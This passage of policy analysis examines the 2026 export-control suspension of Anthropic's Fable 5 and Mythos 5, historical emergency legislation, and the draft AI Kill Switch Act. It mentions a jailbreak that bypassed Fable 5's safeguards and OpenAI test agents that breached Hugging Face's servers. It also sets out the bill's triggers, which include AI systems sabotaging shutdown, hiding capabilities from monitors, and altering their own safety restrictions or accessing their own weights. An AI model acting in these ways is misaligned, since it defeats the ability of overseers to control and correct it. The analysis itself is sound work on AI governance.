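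Under the regulations, an export can take place entirely within the United States. If a Canadian engineer in a San Francisco office reads a controlled design, this counts as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required the company, until further notice, to get a licence before exporting its Mythos or Fable models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg reporting quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds he cited. One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national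 security. The other is a regulation on the risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

An official's judgement that the risk was unacceptable therefore triggered the order. No judge or legislator had to agree first, and the order had no end date.

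### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer, only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and told the company. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of every company's frontier models.

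Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two versions of what happened on Friday 12 June. An administration official said the government spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw its latest model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., almost three hours after that deadline. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

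On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American institutions to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign staff work with it again. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day.

### The disputed facts

David Sacks, a presidential adviser and the administration's former AI czar, gave the government's version on X. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way of bypassing a model's safeguards, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), Sacks said the administration then acted reluctantly and hoped to see Fable 5 back on sale soon. He said the flaw allowed "operability of a cyber weapon".

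Anthropic called the flaw narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the technique had exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said that it had received only verbal evidence. In later tests, described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

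Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter raised a different concern, that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Other reports said a Chinese group had already gained access to Mythos, but Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that they rest on one source and that Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it. These concerns are compatible, since a bypass matters more if a hostile state is likely to use it.

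The public evidence about the flaw favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company. Katie Moussouris, a security expert whom Anthropic asked to review the research, concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. Anthropic also says that researchers at CAISI, the government's own testing body, consider both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. According to CNN's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government claimed that the bypass could give Fable 5 "Mythos-level capabilities". If that was right, almost anyone could have used a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. If the bypass unlocked only routine code checking, as Anthropic says, withdrawing the model prevented very little. There is less evidence on whether Amodei refused a reasonable request, because only the two sides have described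 the conversation.

Hoefer also points to a disagreement that better facts would not settle. Under one test, a government should control a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Under the other, a dangerous ability is enough, however common it has become. Anthropic relied on the first test. There is a serious argument for the second, since a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But applied consistently, the second test would also have covered the competing models that Anthropic tested, and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict those.

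### Is using a model remotely an export?

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things the government might have been controlling: the weights, dangerous outputs, and any access to the running model. The table applies each reading to three people the letter covered.

| What the law controls | A foreign engineer at Anthropic's American office handles the weights | A user in Canada gets working attack code from the model | A user in Canada asks for help with a contract |
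|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, a deemed export | No, the weights stay on the server | No |
| Dangerous outputs | No, unless the engineer also receives such outputs | Arguably yes | No |
| Any access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Export-control law fits model weights best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them. A control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including researchers needed to fix the flaw.

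The argument about outputs depends on the definition of technology. If information needed to use controlled cyberattack software counts as technology, a model's answer containing that information may count too. Mayer Brown's lawyers object that the letter did not identify the controlled items for which the models were necessary. Even if it had, this reading would justify blocking only certain answers. To justify banning every foreign user, officials would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block those answers, and the facts about that are disputed.

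Only the third reading matches the whole order, and it has the weakest legal support. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought BIS lacked the power. The government could reply that an agency may change its interpretation, and that Congress sometimes legislates to confirm an existing power. But it would have to explain why it used a private letter to one company to change a position that industry had relied on for years.

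The choice of regulation is another weakness. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, the military-intelligence provision concerns users from a defined set of countries, whereas the order covered nearly every foreigner. The government might answer that a foreign intelligence service can use an account opened in a friendly country, which is a reason for caution about unknown customers abroad but hardly justifies excluding Anthropic's own staff. The essay also suggests that Anthropic could rely on an exception for widely available software. If remote access to Fable 5 counts as transferring the software, Anthropic had arguably made it available to everyone, and if it does not, there was no export. The argument would be much weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use.

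Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June, claiming a contractual right to use Fable 5 and arguing that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The government lifted the order a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

### What the order stopped, and whom it hurt

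The order prohibited foreigners from using the models without a license. It also affected Americans because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that verifies nationality could keep serving Americans under an identical order. The law firm Greenberg Traurig has advised business customers to identify which of their foreign employees have access to such models, so a future order might cause them less disruption. This would be good for customers but would make export controls less effective for stopping the use of a model in an emergency.

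The order also did not require Anthropic to stop running the models internally. Cutting off public access may be enough when the danger comes from public misuse, but it would do little to stop a model from escaping its developer or an executive from secretly using one to seize power.

Cyber defenders were among those who lost access. According to Fortune (2026), security experts argued in an open letter that other AI systems had been finding bugs and producing working exploits since the previous year, so the order denied attackers little. CEPA (2026), a policy institute, adds that Chinese models, which have fewer safeguards and are beyond the reach of American export controls, will probably match Fable 5 within months. Defenders probably lost more with Mythos 5 than with Fable 5, whose filters already blocked much legitimate security work.

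The order also made Anthropic cut off allied governments without warning. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, wrote that a country dependent on others for its technology can be "unplugged overnight". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* points out that a week before the order, Trump had directed national security agencies to make sure that no company could disable an AI system on which American missions depended.

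### No hearing and no published standard

The government gave Anthropic no hearing before the order took effect and did not publish the letter. American and British testers had examined Fable 5 before its release, but no public standard specified which findings would lead to a restriction. Two days before the letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against arbitrary decisions.

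On 18 June, four House members from both parties sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). The members asked what evidence supported the finding, whether other models had the same ability, and what would persuade the department to lift the order. They also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for identifying emerging technologies.

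The export lawyer Loveless (2026) argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that a quick suspension prevents a possible harm while officials examine the technical evidence. That would be a persuasive defence of a short hold followed by a review, but no independent body was due to examine the evidence after this order, so Anthropic had to negotiate with the department that had issued it.

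### The terms of release

Anthropic trained a new safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. In the letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had pledged to "proactively deter and address security risks" and would work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, 2026, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*). The company also agreed to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), which cites Reuters.

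Anthropic published four commitments of its own:

- earlier government access to its most capable models and their safeguards;
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse;
- staff and computing power for joint research;
- work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic is also drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how much capability a jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. If the government and Anthropic had both accepted such a scale in June, they could at least have argued about the same four questions.

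Most of these commitments are sensible, and some would help in a real emergency. But the government secured them from one company while that company's main products were offline, relying on a legal theory no court had tested, and competitors had no matching obligations.

### From one company to a wider policy

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. OpenAI objected to making this kind of government access process the long-term default. The request weakens the suspicion that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon, although OpenAI received a request before releasing its model, while Anthropic received an order after releasing its models.

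In November, BIS published a rule on remote access that covers chips and servers rather than models. It restricts data centres from using advanced American chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. BIS had previously advised that selling computing capacity was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed Congress to change the law. The rule gives BIS a public example of controlling a service, which may help it defend another order like the one against Anthropic.

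The same rule formally removed a Biden-era control on the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration had never enforced, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The government gave up its published control on weights, the part of a model that fits export law best. BIS can still send another letter, but a developer cannot look up in advance which abilities would prompt one.

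## Emergency laws drafted before the emergency

Much of the argument over the Anthropic order was about whether an export law could be used to withdraw a model. A government can settle such questions by writing its emergency law before the emergency. The result may be a reserve bill, a dormant statute, or a model text that outside lawyers publish for legislatures to copy or change.

### Britain's defence regulations, 1939

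Between the world wars, British officials drafted and constantly revised a set of Defence Regulations, detailed wartime rules that needed an Act of Parliament to give them force. In early 1939 they worried that war might leave no time to pass an Act, so they split the rules in two. Code A contained what the government would need at once and could bring in during peacetime. Code B contained harsher restrictions on civil liberties, which they held back.

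Because the detail was already in the regulations, Parliament only had to pass an enabling bill. It did so on 24 August 1939, the day after Germany and the Soviet Union signed their non-aggression pact. UK Parliament's *Commons Sitting of 24 August 1939 Series 5 Vol. 351* (1939) contains about 18,300 words of debate on the bill, fewer than on the international situation that afternoon, and detailed discussion of only three clauses. At 9.11 p.m. members were still arguing about how long the powers should last. One member, Harvey, wanted Parliament to be able to renew them for less than a year at a time, and reminded the House that the Home Secretary "loathes and dislikes this Bill", according to UK Parliament's *HC Deb 24 August 1939 vol 351 cc102-9* (1939). The bill became law soon after 10 p.m.

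Section 1 of the *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1939* let the government make any regulations that seemed "necessary or expedient" for purposes such as public safety, including regulations that amended Acts of Parliament. The King approved the first 104 regulations the day after the Act was passed, according to the press report *Safety of the Realm* (1939). Members of Parliament had therefore not debated these regulations when they debated the Act.

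Two months later, members attacked the regulations as too strict in what the *Waikato Times*' *Emergency Powers* (1939) called a "stormy debate," and the minister Samuel Hoare promised to bring the rules back with amendments. So the Commons could still correct a law it had passed in a day, but people had lived under the rules in the meantime.

Despite the preparation, the Act had gaps. A week later, a separate statute dealt with compensation for property the government took. In 1940 Parliament passed a second Act that required people to place themselves and their property at the government's disposal. UK Parliament's *Emergency Powers (Defence) Act 1940* notes that some historians think the second Act did more to intimidate the enemy than to help run the war.

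### From influenza to coronavirus

Britain's next big reserve bill resulted from Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal for a severe influenza pandemic in October 2016. The health department and the Cabinet Office's emergency planners then led work on a draft law for all four nations of the United Kingdom. It consisted largely of "easements", which relax ordinary rules so that hospitals and other services can keep running with fewer staff. According to a table of lessons from Cygnus published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), the draft was the initial basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020.

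On 21 January 2020 the draft was still called the *Pandemic Influenza (Emergency) Bill* (2020). It had a placeholder for the minister's name, a clause defining the "emergency period", and clauses on the emergency registration of nurses and other health workers. The bill reached Parliament 58 days later. In a submission that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also released, officials said they were still settling the contents with the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments. Once everyone agreed, they would ask the party managers to speed the bill through Parliament, aiming for royal assent by 31 March, before the expected peak.

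The UK government made its first coronavirus regulations on 10 February under a 1984 public health law, according to the House of Commons Library (2020). Ministers introduced the new bill on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March. The draft saved time on wording, but the government still needed two months to decide what it wanted in the bill.

The Act has 102 sections and 29 schedules, and UK Parliament's *Coronavirus Bill Explanatory Notes* (2020) lists food supply, sick pay, inquests, port closures, video hearings in court and the postponement of elections among its subjects. Some of these provisions suited the new disease well, because any severe pandemic leaves hospitals and courts short of staff. The UK government's *Coronavirus bill* (2020) describes the powers as "for use only if needed". They included powers over gatherings and premises, but England's lockdown rules, which took effect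 the day after royal assent, were made under the 1984 law instead.

Parliament had little analysis of the bill to work from. The government did not have to produce a formal impact assessment, because the bill was temporary emergency legislation. It had assessed the effects on equality, but did not publish that assessment, in the Department of Health & Social Care's *Coronavirus Act 2020* (2020), until 28 July, four months after the vote. A House of Lords committee reported on 23 March, the day the Commons first debated the bill in full. According to Alexandra Sinclair, writing for the Legal Action Group, the committee found that the powers to postpone elections and to set aside certain Acts were not expressly tied to coronavirus or any other health emergency. Critics also disliked the two-year term, which was much longer than Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act, allows.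 The government added a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers.

If outsiders had been able to read the draft and complain, officials could have added the missing link to a health emergency during the three years after Cygnus. The January text became public through the Inquiry in 2023.

### Two American laws on standby

In August 1970 Congress gave President Nixon the power to control wages, prices and rents, which he did not want. According to Financial History (2021), the Democratic majority knew this and meant to embarrass him, and it put the Economic Stabilization Act in the same bill as an extension of the Defense Production Act. Nixon wrote in his *Statement on Signing Bill Extending the Defense Production Act* (1970) that he would have withheld his approval if the two measures had not been joined. *Economic Stabilization Act* (Murphy, 1986) recounts that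 he also said Congress should make controls mandatory if it favoured them, and that he had no intention of using the power.

On 15 August 1971, 363 days after signing the Economic Stabilization Act, Nixon used it to freeze wages, prices and rents for 90 days. The law let him issue "such orders as he may deem appropriate", so he did not have to prove that anything had changed since he signed it. According to Murphy, the change was that more Americans disapproved of his economic policies.

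To run the freeze, the Office of Emergency Preparedness borrowed staff from the tax service, which had 360 offices, and from a farm agency with 2,019, according to Financial History. Surveys showed strong public support for the freeze. A meat cutters' union sued on 10 September, arguing that Congress could not give the president such a power, but a federal court upheld the law that October.

The controls lasted far longer than 90 days. Congress extended the Act twice at Nixon's request, and it expired at the end of April 1974. By then Nixon, who had opposed the Act, wanted to keep mandatory controls on medical care and construction, as he said in his *Statement About the Termination of the Economic Stabilization Program* (1974). His successor, Gerald Ford, refused to seek even standby controls, citing "recent experience".

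Nixon may have sincerely opposed the power at first, but he still used it, so an AI bill should not depend on the present government's assurances either.

The Credit Control Act of 1969 let the president authorise the Federal Reserve to control "any or all extensions of credit", but no president used it for more than ten years. On 13 March 1980, with inflation high, the Treasury secretary asked whether a proposed order would be legal. The reply, *The President's Authority to Regulate Extensions of Credit* (1980), bears the same date. Jimmy Carter signed *Executive Order 12201* (1980) the next day. It included the legally required finding that controls were necessary to fight inflation caused by excessive credit.

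The main rule for consumer credit required lenders that increased their unsecured lending to deposit 15% of the increase in an account that paid no interest, according to Time's *Jimmy Carter vs. Inflation*. Paul Volcker, who ran the Federal Reserve, later said that officials had designed the credit card rule to be mild. It applied only when card lending passed its earlier peak, which it would not reach for months. But people cut up their cards and mailed the pieces to the president, car sales dropped, and the economy "fell like a rock", according to an interview that Kling quotes in *Forgotten Macroeconomic History*.

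The Federal Reserve removed the controls within months. In *Credit Control Revocation*, Carter said they had stopped the excessive use of credit and that he was prepared to use the power again. Volcker's account suggests instead that the public reacted more to the announcement than to the rule. Other factors were also pushing the economy down, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the controls caused. Still, an unfamiliar power can frighten people it does not cover. An order suspending one AI model might similarly alarm hospitals that use a different one.

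### A model law for fifty states

Soon after the September 2001 attacks, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked lawyers at Georgetown and Johns Hopkins universities to draft a law that states could adopt for epidemics and bioterrorism. Lawrence Gostin led the seven authors, according to Lagay (2004) in *The Proposed Model State Emergency Health Powers Act*. They published a first draft on 23 October 2001 and a second on 21 December.

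State lawmakers were annoyed that nobody had consulted them about the model act. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Lawmakers Not Keen on Model Public Health Law* (2001) reported that legislators from nearly a dozen states went through it line by line on 5 December, and described the outcome as a rejection. Opponents came from both sides of politics. The ACLU's *Q&A On the Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* said the act threatened medical privacy and returned to a time before the law recognised basic protections for fairness. The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Model State Emergency Health Powers Act* called it an assault on civil liberties.

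Even so, lawmakers in 36 states and the District of Columbia introduced bills based on it. Twenty states and the District enacted a version or were expected to do so shortly. Legislatures could adopt only the provisions they liked, and a text that critics had attacked for months was probably safer to borrow from than one that nobody had scrutinized. But because states could choose different provisions, officials responding to a crisis that crossed state lines would face different laws in different places.

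### Comparing the three forms

| | Reserve bill | Dormant statute | Model text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed once a crisis begins | One to six days in Parliament in the British cases, after ministers had agreed the contents | A day or less; Carter signed the day after his lawyers replied | Too slow, unless a legislature has already passed it |
| Scrutiny | Very little before the vote | Time for a full debate before enactment, but no vote before use | Anyone can criticise it before any vote |
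| Fit to the actual crisis | Good, if officials keep revising it | Depends on old wording, so legislators tend to write it broadly | General, and legislatures must adapt it |
| Risk of early use | Low, because the legislature must vote first | High, because one person can decide | None until enacted, then the same as for a dormant statute |

The table probably overstates how well the reserve bill would work in an American AI crisis. In both British cases, ministers had a majority in the Commons and the opposition was willing to help. In the United States, two chambers must agree, and a single senator can slow a bill by objecting to a quick vote. A model that copies itself onto rented computers could also do most of its damage before even a legislature as fast as the Parliament of 1939 had finished debating.

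A dormant statute is fast enough, but the Nixon case shows the risk of drafting one loosely. Legislators could combine a narrow dormant statute with a reserve bill. The statute might let officials order a short hold that expires automatically, while the bill would contain the longer and harsher measures, which only the legislature could bring into force. British officials made a similar division in 1939 with Codes A and B, though they did not plan a separate vote on each rule.

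### The Center for AI Policy's model bill

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an American research and advocacy group, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a model bill meant for Congress to enact immediately rather than hold until a crisis. In the group's *Release* (2024), its director, Jason Green-Lowe, argued that the government "must be prepared to intervene rapidly in an AI-related emergency". Most of the bill would set up a new agency to issue permits for powerful AI systems, and one part covers emergencies.

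According to *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading by the blogger thezvi, the bill's emergency section lets the president declare an emergency for up to a year over a national security risk from AI. A longer emergency needs approval from Congress. During an emergency, the government could suspend permits, require safety measures, restrict access to hardware or stop work on frontier AI altogether. The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* (2024), a hostile article, quotes a clause allowing the government to "seize, sequester, or encrypt model weights". Anyone who ignored an emergency order and failed to take steps within their power to comply would commit a felony. Thezvi says felonies under the bill carry 10 to 25 years in prison.

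An agency could also start using the emergency powers without the president. Replying to a critic in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, Green-Lowe (2024) wrote that the powers would lapse after two months unless the president approved them. That is a useful limit on an agency, but two months is a long time for an AI company to be offline. The Anthropic order lasted only 18 days and still drew serious complaints.

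The model bill also contains a clause headed "Major Questions Doctrine", which states that Congress intends to delegate these powers and that courts should interpret the Act broadly. Three of the justices who later struck down Trump's tariffs did so partly because Congress had not clearly authorised something so important. The clause would make that objection harder to raise, but it could not answer a constitutional one. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint", meaning that it would make people seek permission before they speak or publish. A court might see the bill's temporary emergency orders differently from its permit system.

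Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute called it the most authoritarian technology bill he had read in his career. Thezvi also disliked states of emergency, and worried that a government might create one to use the powers. But he thought a president must be able to stop a dangerous AI project, and that it was better to write this power into law than to have a president do it anyway under another name. This is the best argument for drafting in advance, and the June order strengthened it, because the government stopped two models without a law written for the purpose. The argument justifies some kind of written power, but not a general moratorium or a year-long term.

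The group's 2025 version answered some of the criticism. According to Center for AI Policy (2025), it exempts developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and its emergency section compensates innocent parties. In its *Model Legislation* (2025), the group also invited congressional offices to split off any part they liked. An office that took only the emergency section would have to rewrite it, because the power to suspend permits has no effect without a permit system. Congress now has its own bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act.

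### What an AI draft should leave blank

Officials who write a reserve bill have to guess which facts will have changed by the time anyone needs it. For AI, the draft should probably leave these open:

- *The systems covered.* The 2024 model bill starts monthly testing at 10^24 computing operations, while California's reporting law starts at 10^26, a hundred times higher. The two rules impose different duties, but an old threshold could easily cover the wrong models. Legislators could name the models and companies in a schedule at the back of the bill.
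- *The facts that justify it.* The draft can list the findings a minister must make, such as that the developer cannot contain the system, and leave space for the evidence.
- *The measure.* The bill can offer a menu, from blocking certain requests to stopping all inference. The right choice depends on what companies can do at the time, including whether they can tell foreign users from domestic ones, which Anthropic could not in June 2026.
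- *The starting date.* The maximum length should already be in the text.

The 2024 model bill would give the new agency 12 months after enactment to define an "extremely high-concern" system and 30 months to write the rules for deploying one. If a crisis came in the first year, officials would have emergency powers but no agreed definition of the most dangerous systems. With a reserve bill, the legislature would set that definition itself when it voted.

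The draft should settle expiry, appeals, compensation and penalties in advance, because legislators in a hurry are unlikely to improve them. In 1939 Britain passed its compensation law a week after its emergency powers law, and its 2020 coronavirus law began with a two-year term. Someone also has to keep the draft current, as officials did with the Defence Regulations between the wars. An annual exercise in which lawmakers try to pass the draft would show whether they understand it and which clauses they would reject.

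Publishing most of the draft would be sensible, but it could prompt people to act before the restrictions take effect. Reason's *Viewpoint*, an opinion piece from the Carter years, argued that credit controls have to come as a surprise, because borrowers who expect rationing will rush to borrow first. Similarly, a developer who expected a ban on releasing model weights could publish them while the legislature was still debating, and no later law could bring the copies back. A dormant statute should therefore let officials impose a short hold on releasing weights before the debate begins.

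## American proposals for a power to shut down AI systems

Several American politicians now want an emergency law specifically for AI. The most detailed proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), would require the largest AI companies to keep a working way to stop their systems and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026. The text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), is a draft from ten days earlier. It probably differs little from the bill as introduced, since Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* describes the introduced bill and matches the draft on coverage, triggers and orders.

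### Which systems and companies the bill covers

The bill applies to an AI system if developing it took computing power that would cost more than $100 million at prevailing American cloud prices. It applies only if the company also offers the system to others, for example through a hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

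The draft does not specify whether the department should value a model's computing at current cloud prices or at the prices when the company built it. If the department used current prices and they dropped by 30%, a model that took $140 million of computing would fall below the draft's threshold. California's threshold of 10^26 operations avoids this problem, because the number of operations that went into a model never changes.

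The revenue test favours newcomers. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably meet it through models they have sold for some time, and a company that meets it through one model arguably has to be able to stop its others too. But a start-up that released a dangerous first model in January 2027 could not meet the test before January 2028, however quickly its sales grew. A company that gave away its model weights and earned nothing from them would never meet it.

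The Department of Homeland Security could close these gaps, because the draft tells it to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. It must consider, among other things, what the systems can do and how companies make their weights available. This flexibility is useful for a technology that changes quickly, but the draft sets no minimum for either threshold, so the department would largely decide which companies it can give orders to.

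### What a company must be able to stop

Within the same 90 days, the department would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to be able to:

- stop inference;
- end users' access to the system;
- suspend an account, a user or a "use pattern" that the company or the department identifies as a risk;
- shut the system down.

Under the proposals, officials would order a company to shut down its AI system, and the company itself would do so on its own servers. No federal law currently requires companies to maintain this ability, according to MyJoyOnline's *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI goes rogue*.

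The draft also lists milder measures, such as slowing inference, disabling one capability, or moving customers to a backup or an earlier version of the model. The sponsors' press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), presents these as a graduated framework that the bill would establish, but the draft only obliges the department to consider requiring such a framework. A firm duty to keep a fallback would be better, since Anthropic's customers had a fallback in June only because the company's older models stayed online.

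The list of four required abilities does not mention training. "Shut down" might cover a training run, but a company could reasonably read the list as applying only to systems already in use. This would matter if a model became dangerous before release.

### What counts as an incident

The secretary may issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

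- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- its unintended conduct causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second is a harm trigger with a much lower threshold than the 50 deaths and $1 billion in California's definition of a catastrophic risk. The other three require no harm, so the secretary could act on an early warning such as a model hiding its actions from a monitor. The secretary could not act on a prediction, however, because the draft's order clause requires an incident that has already happened. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation supports the bill, described it as letting the government act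 when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm", but the draft mentions credible risk only in the passage on graduated measures.

The loss-of-control definition is also very loose. Its examples are serious, such as a system that changes its own safety restrictions or gains access to its own weights, but the definition is not limited to them. A customer-service agent that gives refunds against its instructions is arguably pursuing a goal its operator did not intend. The main protection against misuse is that an order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, and a court would have to decide what that means.

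### Orders, evidence and appeals

The secretary would act through the director of CISA and would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, though neither could veto the decision. The secretary could then order any of the four actions that companies must be able to take. The draft does not require a declared emergency or a judge's approval. Unlike California's proposal, it also does not require a finding that the company has failed to contain the problem itself.

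After receiving an order, the company must preserve the model weights and telemetry (the system's operating records), tell users how the order may affect them, and confirm to the department that it has complied. The department must verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress. Preserving this evidence would help investigators, but the duty to do so begins only with the order. A company has 15 days to report an incident and could lose important logs in that time without breaking this law. The duty should begin when the company learns of the incident.

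A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the secretary does not answer within five days, the request is denied. The company may also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. That court took more than 15 months to strike down the Energy Department's order on the Michigan coal plant, although it could suspend a shutdown order much sooner.

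The slow process matters because the draft sets no expiration date for orders and does not require the secretary to lift an order once the danger has passed. That is a serious omission in an emergency law, and Congress could easily fix it by making each order expire after a few days unless the secretary renews it on new evidence.

### Would the fines work?

A company that breaks the law could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it violates the section on emergency orders. The table compares the larger fine with a company's average daily revenue. OpenAI's figure is based on a late-September Axios report that cited unnamed sources and put the company's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion.

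| Annual revenue | Revenue per day | Maximum fine compared with one day's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $500 million, the bill's threshold | $1.4 million | About 15 times as much |
| $7.3 billion | $20 million | The same |
| $70 billion, OpenAI's reported rate | $192 million | About 10% |

The fine would be ruinous for the smallest covered company but small for OpenAI. A company whose system earns more than $7.3 billion a year could lose more revenue by obeying a shutdown order than it would pay in fines for refusing, though a shutdown would also save computing costs and many subscribers would keep paying for a while. The department can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, so the threat of one would hardly worry a large company on the first day of a crisis. The department could also refer the case to the attorney general, who could ask a court to enforce the order,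 and few companies would defy a court. A maximum fine tied to the system's daily revenue would deter large companies better. IEEPA similarly allows penalties of twice the value of a transaction.

Another clause further weakens the penalties by excusing any violation caused by a "technical defect" that the company corrects within 30 days of discovering it. This is sensible for a late form or a faulty log. But the clause applies to the whole section, so a company whose shutdown mechanism failed during an emergency might escape a fine by repairing it three weeks later. Congress could exclude emergency orders from the clause.

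### Applying the bill to the incidents of summer 2026

Lieu's office claims that the bill addresses both the Hugging Face breach and the problem that led the Commerce Department to use export law against Anthropic. The draft's wording makes both claims doubtful.

The bill would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach for two reasons. The first is that, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger model it had not yet released caused the breach together. This is probably the smaller obstacle, because the definition of a covered system does not require a release, and OpenAI would qualify as a company through its other products.

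The exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing" is more difficult. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. But the draft does not define "other structured testing" or limit it to controlled environments, so OpenAI could argue that its test was still running throughout the attack. The annual rule-making could not solve this, because the department may revise the definitions of covered companies and systems but not that of an incident.

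Even without the exclusion, officials would have to show that the breach was an incident of one of the four kinds. Nobody died, and no one has described a shutdown instruction that the agents could have resisted. The most likely category is loss of control, but OpenAI said the test prompted the models to "pursue advanced exploitation". Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) quotes Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying the system "was directed to do something, and then did it". The government would answer that OpenAI directed its models to attack test targets, not another company. I think the government would be right, but it would be arguing the point in the middle of an emergency.

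An order would also have come too late to stop the attack, because OpenAI identified its own agents a week after it ended. The department could still have restricted the models during its investigation, which might have prevented another attack.

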